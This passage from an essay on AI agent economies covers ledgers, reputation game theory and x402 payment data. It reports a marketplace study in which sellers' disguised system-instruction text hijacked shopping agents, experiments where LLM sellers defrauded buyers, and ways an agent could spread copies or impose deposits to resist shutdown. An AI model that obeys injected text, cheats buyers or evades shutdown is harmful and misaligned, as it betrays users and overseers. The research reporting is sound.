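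Courts and police are much cheaper, since a single police force deters thousands of thefts. This may be the best economic reason for AI agents to want human law even when they could manage without it.

Budish's argument applies less strongly to some other designs. Bitcoin miners use chips that are good for little else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also ruin the attacker's equipment. Budish accepts this but replies that the system is then open to attack by anyone who would profit from its collapse. Proof of stake can be cheaper still. If the firms' validators have deposited 300 tokens and attackers would forfeit a third of that, they would lose 100 to gain 50. The running cost is mainly whatever the 300 tokens could have earned elsewhere. The deposits still have to grow with the value at risk. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) also found that a ledger can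 punish attackers without harming honest validators only under certain conditions, such as a reliable limit on how late messages arrive.

The three firms could also drop the open competition and keep the ledger themselves, requiring two of their three signatures for every change. This would cost almost nothing, but any two firms could rob the third, which would have no court to turn to.

### The DAO and the two Ethereums

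In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a fund called The DAO. The fund was a smart contract, and its terms stated that the code took priority over any description of it. The code mistakenly sent ether to investors who withdrew money before it updated their balances. In June, somebody wrote a contract that triggered another withdrawal each time it received a payment, before its balance was updated. It took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

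Every step of the attack followed the program as written, and an anonymous letter that claimed to come from the attacker argued that the ether therefore rightfully belonged to the attacker. Most of the Ethereum community disagreed. The fund's own rules kept the ether from leaving for about a month, and in that time developers wrote new software that would move it to a contract for refunding the investors, without a signature from the attacker's key. In July, most miners and exchanges adopted the new software. A minority refused on the principle that nobody should rewrite a ledger, and continued the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held the ether.

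Both versions were valid under their own rules, so no calculation could settle which was the real Ethereum. People settled it by choosing which software to run and which coin to buy, and the version with the refund became far more valuable. Like the line of stones in Searle's parable, the ledger had its status only because people accepted it.

AI validators could probably choose which record to follow. They can already run the software, and language models in the naming experiments converged on a shared choice with nobody in charge. *The Agent Economy* proposes that organisations whose voting members are AI agents decide on changes to the ledger's rules. Agents might also decide in minutes what took people a month. If they alone chose which record to follow, and sold their services only for tokens on that record, their ledger would be closed in rules.

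A ledger validated by AI agents might be easier to take over. If most validators ran copies of one model, an argument that fooled one of them could fool nearly all. A few well-connected agents might also sway the rest, as they did in the network simulations. A thief might then find it easier to persuade the validators than to outspend them.

### A wallet is not a server

Allen and colleagues think that companies selling wallets for AI agents confuse three ideas when they say, as they often do, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *Automation* means that an agent can make payments without a person approving each one. *Intelligence autonomy* means that it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. *Execution autonomy* means that a program keeps running even when somebody tries to tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides automation, which an ordinary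 payment company can also provide. It doesn't make the agent smarter, and whoever runs the servers can still turn the agent off.

Xu is more optimistic about ledgers. In Xu's view, an agent remains a tool as long as a person holds its bank account or its keys, and a ledger removes that dependence because the agent can create its own key, enforce its contracts through escrow and buy what it needs in tiny amounts. *The Agent Economy* describes a possible system in which owners of AI chips register their machines on a ledger, agents bid for time on them, and smart meters settle the electricity bill. An agent could then fund itself with no human handling the money.

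A shared ledger lets an agent hold money without a bank account, but the owner of the server it runs on can still shut it down. An agent could spread copies of itself over machines with many different owners, so that no single owner could stop it. A contract could also make an owner who shuts the agent down forfeit a deposit. Neither measure helps if the owners act together, or if a government orders them to. The agent's money is also at risk, because its secret key has to be stored somewhere, and a host that can read the server's memory can copy the key and take everything. Xu proposes running agents inside the sealed areas of chips, which again requires trusting the chip's maker.

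Smart contracts do have execution autonomy, since a program on a large ledger runs on thousands of computers and no single owner can stop it. An agent could leave its savings in such a program with standing instructions that would outlast the agent. But today's blockchains are far too slow and expensive to run a large AI model, so the agent's decision-making has to stay on ordinary servers. Allen and colleagues have the stronger argument for now. Xu does not really want full independence anyway, since *The Agent Economy* also calls for emergency kill switches and for critical infrastructure to stay under human jurisdiction.

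### When the mathematics fails

A ledger can protect property only if nobody can work out a secret key from a public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which use different mathematics.

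On 2 December, three American security agencies had already issued a joint warning about the discoveries. Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*, reports that bitcoin fell the next day to its lowest price since August 2024, although the warning did not mention any cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the official guidance as a sign that curves of this size may be broken. The joint statement neither confirms nor denies this, so nobody outside a small group knows whether the weaknesses affect any major ledger.

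If they do, an attacker could calculate an owner's secret key and sign payments that the ledger's computers would accept as the owner's. Old entries would stay as they were, because the fingerprints that link the blocks use different mathematics. The owner would have no claim to the stolen tokens unless the ledger's users agreed to create one, whereas a homeowner whose lock fails still owns the house and can ask a court to remove the burglar.

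Ledgers can still work after the discovery if they switch to post-quantum signatures, and Stone reports that two blockchains, Solana and Zcash, are speeding up their plans to do so. The hard cases are accounts whose owners have died, lost their keys or stopped running. Nobody can sign to move those tokens to a new kind of key, so the blockchain's users would have to decide whether to freeze the tokens or leave them for the first attacker who works out the old key. As with The DAO, no signature or proof on the ledger can settle that choice.

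## What would make AI agents keep their bargains?

When a ledger can't enforce a deal, such as an unsecured loan or a repair that is hard to check, an agent needs another reason to keep its word. The usual reason is to be able to go on trading.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the compute firm and the repair firm swap computing time for repairs once a month. Each can do its job properly or skimp. The first number in each cell is the compute firm's payoff and the second is the repair firm's.

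| | Repair firm does the work | Repair firm skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute firm does the work** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Compute firm skimps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more by skimping whatever the other firm does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other does the work and 1 instead of 0 if the other skimps. If the firms meet only once, both skimp and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had done the work. T stands for the temptation of 5, R for the reward of 3 and P for the punishment of 1.

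Now let them trade every month with no known end. Each firm values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff today. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the firm is impatient or if trade may soon stop. Both firms do the work until the other skimps, and skimp ever after. An honest firm gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that skimps today gets T once and P every month from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

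R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, an honest firm can expect 30 and a cheat only 14. The deal is then a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps without any court having to recognise it, because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

The condition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two firms that expect each other to skimp will both skimp, however patient they are. The agreement also fails if the firms know which month will be their last, by the same backward reasoning that makes a token worthless when everyone knows the shutdown date.

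In a larger market a firm may rarely meet the same partner twice, so its incentive to stay honest depends on how quickly other firms learn that it has cheated. If a cheat can collect 5 a month for n months before everyone finds out, the condition for honesty becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At a discount factor of 0.9, everyone has to find out within six months, because 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) meets the condition but 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) does not.

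### Starting again under a new name

These calculations assume that a cheat keeps the same identity. If it can return next month as a newcomer, and the others trust newcomers, it avoids the punishment. Each time it cheats, it gains T − R = 2, minus only what it pays to re-enter.

The cheat pays that entry cost, F, next month, so its present value is δF, and cheating isn't profitable if δF ≥ 2. F therefore has to be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.22, at a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 4 at a discount factor of 0.5. Honest newcomers also have to pay F. For an agent that wants to make a single trade worth 3, an entry cost of 2.22 takes about three quarters of the benefit.

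*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which traders meet at random, everyone can see the record attached to each name, and new names are free. Honesty can survive there if newcomers "pay their dues" by dealing honestly with established traders who often cheat them, because this makes a good record worth keeping. The dues fall mostly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does appreciably better in a large market where traders occasionally make mistakes.

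They also calculate that if a share α of traders leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is at most 1 − α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would give. The loss is at least about 5% if a tenth of the traders leave each round and about 14% if a quarter do. A market of agents that people start up for one task and then delete would have very high turnover.

Charging newcomers an explicit fee would spare them the mistreatment, but a fee that deters rich cheats may shut out poor traders. Honest traders would get a bond back, but somebody would have to decide who had cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so traders stay anonymous but can't start again under a new name in the same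 market.

The intermediary has to know that it hasn't served the same person before, and AI agents make this much harder. An operator could run a thousand copies of one agent under a thousand names, letting some cheat while keeping the rest honest. The market could blame every copy of the underlying model, but that would punish other customers who had merely bought the same model. To blame the operator instead, it would need to know who the operator was, and the obvious way to find out is from a company register or a passport.

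### The Maghribi traders

Merchants have sometimes solved these problems with little apparent help from the state. The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to Palermo for an agent there to sell. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

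The economic historian Avner Greif argues that the traders prevented this through a coalition. Members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because an agent with a clean record had more future business to lose and could be kept honest with lower pay.

The evidence comes from letters that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) discusses Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader whom others suspected of embezzling a fellow trader's money. Abūn complained that nobody would go into business with him and that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif also finds that at most six of the 745 documents in one collection are court records of trade disputes.

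Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this account. They point out that the traders drew up formal partnerships and used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They found no example that proved a coalition had existed, though in the published version of the paper they accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped enforce deals informally. Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts, and that the question is how much they relied on courts to control distant agents.

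Greif's count is good evidence that lawsuits over trade were rare, but weaker evidence that courts were unimportant, because a court that people seldom use can still discourage cheating. Abūn's case shows that a bad reputation could do serious damage, but not that this would have been enough to discourage cheating without courts.

### Judges without police

Gossip works less well as a market grows, since nobody can keep track of thousands of traders. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show how a judge with no power to seize anything could fix this. They were thinking of the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that medieval merchants are said to have run for themselves, and of the Champagne trade fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

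Their starting point is that a cheat's next partner can punish it, even if the victim never meets the cheat again. In the example above, the cheat gains 2 today. If its next partner skimps while the cheat does the work, the cheat gets 0 next month instead of 3. That loss is worth 3δ today, where δ is the discount factor. One round of punishment is therefore enough to deter cheating if δ is at least two thirds and the next partner knows what happened.

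The judge supplies that knowledge cheaply:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If one cheats, the victim can complain, but only if the victim asked beforehand.
3. The judge decides the case and may award damages.
4. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge tells everyone who asks, and they refuse to deal honestly with the cheat until the debt is settled.

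Traders ask the judge about a partner's record because they would otherwise lose the right to complain if cheated. Those who cheat pay the damages the judge awards because they want to trade again. However, a dishonest judge could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can withstand some such threats, but they don't try to cover every form of bribery.

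The history fits the model badly. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, by the 1170s, had appointed special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants sometimes chose rival courts run by towns and the church. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

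This undermines the fairs as an example, but the model's logic doesn't depend on them. The counts themselves used exclusion where their officers could not reach. After people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated.

### Diamonds and drugs

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a modern version in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Diamond dealers in New York often handed over stones on credit, relying on a spoken promise. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, who kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If the loser didn't pay, the club posted the dealer's name and told diamond exchanges around the world.

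Bernstein drew on interviews and the club's rules, and few people dispute that the system worked. But New York courts would enforce an arbitrator's award if asked. Another legal scholar, Barak Richman, has argued that reputation within the trade can't explain why dealers close to retirement didn't steal a fortune in stones. In his account, family businesses and Orthodox Jewish communities kept them honest. A dealer who hoped to leave the business to his children still had reason to protect its reputation, and a community could punish a thief outside the diamond trade.

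Online drug markets come closer to trade between strangers whom no court will help. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, held each buyer's bitcoin in escrow until the goods arrived, and let buyers rate sellers. It also charged new sellers for an account. The computer scientist Nicolas Christin collected the site's public pages for several months in 2012 and found that about 98% of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Buyers usually seem to have received what they paid for, although unhappy customers may not have left ratings.

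Even this trade used things that states supported. Sellers sent drugs through the ordinary post and wanted bitcoins largely because they could exchange them for dollars. Nothing forced the people who ran the markets to keep their bargains, either. In March 2015, the operators of a later site, Evolution, disappeared with roughly $12 million of their users' money.

### What changes when the traders are software

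Unlike people, programs can read each other's decision rules before a deal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, discusses a result that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Suppose each firm hands its decision to a program, and the programs can read each other before choosing. One firm submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, do the work. Otherwise, skimp." If the other firm submits the same program, both firms get 3. If the other firm submits anything else, it gets at most 1. Honesty is then an equilibrium even in a single exchange with no reputation at stake.

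Inspecting code works well for short programs. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them whether the model will keep a promise. Even a harmless update would break the match between two firms' code, and each firm would have to be sure that the code it read was the code running. It is much easier to inspect a small program that controls the payment than the agent that decides to use it.

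Agents can also post collateral. A bond of more than 2 would remove the temptation in the example, if an arbitrator could tell good work from bad. Agents could also exclude cheats faster than the Maghribi traders, who waited weeks for letters, because an agent could check a shared blacklist before every sale. False accusations would spread just as fast as true ones, so the market would need a way to correct them.

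Other differences make cooperation more fragile. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make the same mistakes at the same time. A boycott depends on having enough honest traders to do business without the cheat. If a faulty update led half the market to deliver less than promised on the same day, the rest might have no reliable trading partners.

Agents may also cooperate in ways that harm others. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms, acting independently, learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study that found the same in the German petrol market. A price cartel is also a self-enforcing agreement, so the patience and good records that help agents deal honestly with each other can help them overcharge customers too.

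### How language models behave in markets

Reputation can discipline sellers only if buyers compare offers and look past advertising. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents shopped for customers who wanted certain Mexican dishes or building services, and other agents sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents could search, send messages, propose orders and pay. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

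When the assistants received the three best matches for their customer, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search themselves, and even worse when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

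The assistants also chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever chose the third. This gave quick sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller in such a market gains more from answering fast than from years of good work.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using invented awards, fake reviews, and text disguised as system instructions that told the assistant to buy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often diverted all payments to the lying business, and fake awards and reviews also misled the smaller models. These models are now more than a year old, and their differing results suggest that better models resist such tricks more, although all of them showed the same haste.

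Each Magentic agent started fresh, so none could learn who had cheated it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines repeated dealings in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Car repair is the usual example, and the repair firm's business is another. The seller can do too little work, or do unnecessary work and charge for it.

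The selling agents tried to defraud buyers when they could, both by default and when told to pursue their own interest, and repetition didn't stop them. The buyers did little to discipline cheats because they entered the market whenever prices were low enough and ignored what they could have inferred from those prices about the seller's incentives. Giving sellers a reputation had mixed effects on honesty and no consistent effect on total welfare, and it helped less reliably than in experiments with people. Instructing the sellers to care about fairness or overall efficiency nearly eliminated dishonesty, so the goals designers gave the agents mattered more in this experiment than the incentives around them.

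Experiments with games of pure cooperation found similar results. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 cooperated with a cooperative partner, but after a single defection it never cooperated again. This is the unforgiving rule from the example above, which loses the benefits of cooperation when partners make honest mistakes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested groups in which each agent could give up resources so that another received twice as much. Agents had some information about how their partner had treated others, and later generations learned from the most successful earlier agents. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more generous over ten generations, while GPT-4o groups did not.

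The experiments show that AI agents can sustain cooperation without a court, but also that the same incentives can lead one model to act honestly and another to commit fraud. An agent therefore can't assume that a stranger will respond to the threat of a bad reputation, and needs to see how the stranger has behaved.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

Several projects now offer such records. In June 2026, the crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace where AI agents can hire each other, and it advertises lasting reputations as one of the features (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). The most open system is ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has an identity registry, where anyone can list an agent, and a reputation registry, where others can rate it. A third registry is meant to hold independent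 checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that it was still largely empty.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
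| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. The ratings are even less reliable, because almost anyone can post one. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can open a new account and do it from there. On each chain, about 99% or more of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

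A single rating can ruin a good record because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average that accepts almost any number. If an agent has ten ratings that average 90, one rating of −900 brings its average to zero. Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but averages would still be easy to manipulate. An agent with ten ratings that average 70 would need 20 perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about five cents on Base. The typical agent there has received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating.

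Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts had first received money from the same source. Unrelated people can share a source, so some of the flagged reviewers may not have coordinated. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks like automation. The study didn't measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score, and it offers no evidence that the registry has helped anyone find an honest agent.

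In terms of the earlier calculation, F is close to zero. Xiong and colleagues propose raising it by having the registry require proof of payment for each rating, use the median rating instead of the average, limit the influence of reviewers who share a funder, and make reviewers stake money that they would lose if a rating turned out to be false. Proof of payment gives limited protection, since an operator with two accounts can pay itself. The registry also lets owners transfer an identity to a new owner, so a cheat that can't build a good reputation might buy an identity that already has one.

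### Do agent markets need law?

Hadfield and Koh think that markets need many legal rules to work well, and that AI agents will need similar institutions. Their main argument is about identity. In a village everybody knows who cheated whom, but larger societies had to create identities by law. The Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames so it could tax people. In Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. Even private credit-rating agencies depend on legal names, because a rating is useless if its subject can take on a new identity.

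A registered person or company could answer for everything an agent does, although courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee. Alternatively, the agent could answer for itself, with assets in its own name that a court could seize. Either way, somebody has to decide how long records of an agent's conduct last. Permanent records deter cheating, but they may also send all the business to a few agents with long histories. If agents can falsify their records, cooperation may collapse.

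Someone who favors private ordering, in which traders make and enforce their own rules, could accept most of this. Agents need scarce identities, honest records and someone to settle disputes, but a state need not provide them. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge only keeps a list. Hadfield and Koh themselves allow for this when they write of a court "or comparable digital institution". They also acknowledge that merchants' own institutions played a large part in medieval trade.

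The historical cases give this reply only limited support. Almost every group that enforced its own deals did so where courts also existed. The drug markets had no courts to turn to, and some operators stole the deposits. The merchants and dealers also had an advantage that AI agents lack. Each had one body, a family and a name that neighbours knew, so none could return under many new identities.

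AI agents would have to create that scarcity themselves. An agent-run registry could, for instance, issue one identity per AI chip, using a secret key built into the hardware. A cheat would then need another chip to start again, which would raise F from a fraction of a cent to the price of a chip. No government would have to recognise the registry. But its members would have to trust a human chip maker, as with the sealed areas of chips, because the maker could sell extra keys.

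## How independent are today's AI agent markets?

The markets AI agents use today depend on human companies far more than an agent-run registry would. The most widely used payment system built for agents, x402, lets a program pay during an ordinary web request.

### How an x402 payment works

A web server answers every request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for sites that might one day charge per visit. Card fees made charges of a few cents pointless, so the code went unused until the crypto company Coinbase built the x402 payment protocol around it in May 2025. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now oversees x402 through a body whose 40 founding members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

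Payments are nearly always in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. A stablecoin is a ledger token meant to hold the value of a currency, here the dollar. Most payments settle on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. Suppose the repair firm's agent wants a weather forecast that a website sells for 2 cents.

| Step | What happens | Who it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Somebody puts USDC in the agent's wallet | Usually the agent's developer, and Circle |
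| Request | The agent asks the website for a forecast | The companies that run its model and server |
| Price | The website replies with code 402, the price, an address and the tokens it takes | The seller |
| Signature | The agent signs an authorisation to move 2 cents to that address | Often a wallet company that keeps the key |
| Settlement | A "facilitator" checks the signature, posts the transfer to the ledger and pays the network fee | The facilitator, and the operators of Base |
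| Delivery | The website sends the forecast | The seller |

The agent can make the purchase without a person's approval or an account with the website, but people run every service in the right-hand column.

Some of these companies are easier to replace than others. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, so an agent that one turned away could try another, although the largest handled 64% of payments. Agents have much less choice of currency. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value moved through x402 was in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

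### How many of the payments come from agents?

Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) cites the analytics company Chainalysis, which counted only about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which covers the same Chainalysis report, the largest category of purchases was answers from AI models, and American wallets made 88.1% of those payments.

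A ledger doesn't record whether a payer is an AI agent or a ten-line script that buys the same forecast every hour. Xiong and colleagues add that it doesn't even show whether a payment used x402, because the web request happens off the ledger, which records only an authorised transfer of USDC. Researchers therefore have to infer who is paying from the pattern of payments.

Hodge started with every payment that known facilitators had settled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, about $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total by about half, leaving $25.6 million that looked like commerce.

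He then applied two tests for agents. The looser one counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either used more than one seller or joined the ERC-8004 registry. Of the screened commerce, 7.5% passed the looser test (roughly $1.9 million over the whole period) and 0.6% passed the stricter one (roughly $150,000).

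This analysis is more convincing about wallets that pay themselves than about repeated payments. A wallet paying itself is hard to see as commerce, but an agent could easily pay one supplier the same price every time, and Hodge acknowledges that his tests would mistake that agent for a script. Registration is weak evidence too, since most entries in the ERC-8004 registry are placeholders. Most x402 volume probably doesn't come from AI agents, but any estimate of the exact share is little more than a guess.

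### Where the money goes

Ling and colleagues examined whether each payment reached anyone other than the payer, without trying to settle who is an agent. They studied Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, and counted a transfer as an x402 payment if it carried the mark of an authorised USDC transfer and came through a listed facilitator. They found 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million. They then traced where each paying wallet got its money, grouped wallets that shared an unusual source or had matching custom-made addresses, and followed the money after the seller received it.

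| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

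Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds.

The internal category is less clear-cut. In one group, a funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. This looks like an attempt to inflate the numbers, but a company that manages wallets for its customers might also move money this way while doing real business. Ling and colleagues argue only that such transfers are no more evidence of adoption than entries in a payment company's own books, and they don't accuse anyone of faking. When they gave the benefit of the doubt to every group linked by only one clue, fictitious and internal payments still made up 72% of the total.

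Their estimate of the genuine economy ranges from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The higher figure is an upper limit on payments that were not provably fictitious. The lower one counts only payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no detected link to the seller. It might still include payers with a hidden connection, and it may leave out honest businesses that never joined the catalogue.

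Payment counts are misleading because a payment costs its maker almost nothing. The facilitator pays the network fee, and an operator who pays its own wallets gets the money back. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. Operators also have a reason to inflate their counts, because public websites rank services by number of payments and some crypto projects cite high volumes to promote their tokens.

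The payment history fits this explanation. From October to December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. On 1 January 2026, the dominant facilitator started charging a fee, and the largest sustained fall in the payment data began the same day. Some of the large groups were shutting down that month anyway, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

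More recent data look similar. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, covers August 2026. The $2.6 billion includes every transfer that carries the same mark on five blockchains, and 88% of it went through a single service for moving USDC between blockchains. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the small payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one, a wallet had bought from the same address about three times a second for 52 days. That leaves a small but real market of around 2.2 million payments a month among thousands of buyers and sellers.

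Market concentration on Solana is harder to judge because two counts disagree. Bitquery sampled tiny payments there on one day in August and found that no seller received more than 5.4% of them, which suggests that payments are spread across many sellers. Ling and colleagues counted only payments through known facilitators over a longer period and found that one recipient received 64.5%. Bitquery's sample may include spam, so Ling and colleagues' count seems more reliable.

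### Funds that AI is supposed to run

Some crypto projects sell tokens to the public and promise an AI agent that invests pooled money through trading and lending programs on a ledger. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study involving the research group IC3, started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and closely examined ten investment projects.

Only three of the ten projects actively traded pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies such as lending, and the other five gave advice or ran simulations. Four projects had public wallets that showed their trades, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether an agent had made those trades or a person had signed them by hand. They also interviewed two development teams. One thought that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the other reported that most agents on its platform did little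 more than connect to existing services.

Yu and colleagues chose ten large projects rather than a random sample, so their study doesn't show how many of the other 1,890 trade autonomously. But large projects have the most to gain from proving that their agents work. The data also end in November 2025, and agents have improved since. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (October 2026) still finds no industry-wide benchmark of how well such agents trade.

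The same study found that, across 11 projects' tokens, the projects' own funds were $34.3 million ahead by February 2026, while 925,323 token holders had together lost $191.7 million. The top 1% of the winners took 81.4% of all gains. The tokens' prices had little relation to what the agents earned. People betting on AI were the main source of demand, and a drop in their enthusiasm was enough to cut the average token's price by 93%.

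### Markets built as experiments

Researchers can learn more from a market they build themselves, because they know which traders are agents. In Project Deal, an office market where Claude agents traded for 69 employees, Anthropic had Claude interview each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell. The agents worked from those answers and could not ask again, and one bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to one he already had.

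Anthropic secretly ran the market four times, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku, a weaker model, instead of Opus. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had a different model in each mixed run, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku.

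In one deal, an agent was arguably the customer, choosing 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a present for itself. But an employee had told it to buy one for under $5, Anthropic had funded the budget, and staff still keep the balls in the office on Claude's behalf.

*Economy of Minds* (2026), from a group at Harvard, uses a market for a different purpose: to get a group of agents to solve problems together. John (2026) describes how it works in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. At each stage of a task, agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money and get more chances, while those that keep making useless contributions lose money and may be removed. Over time the agents specialise, although nobody assigns them roles.

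The societies had 10 to 17 agents. On a set of mathematics problems, one built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% correct after practice, while a single agent using the same model scored 51.9%. Results generally got worse when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction, so the gain didn't come just from using more agents.

This is good evidence that prices can coordinate AI agents without a manager, but weaker evidence that agents could run a market alone, because people wrote the rules, picked the problems and decided what counted as success. Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers, hopes to build "institutions of minds", in which agents would work out which rules help and propose new ones.

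### Can an agent pay its own way?

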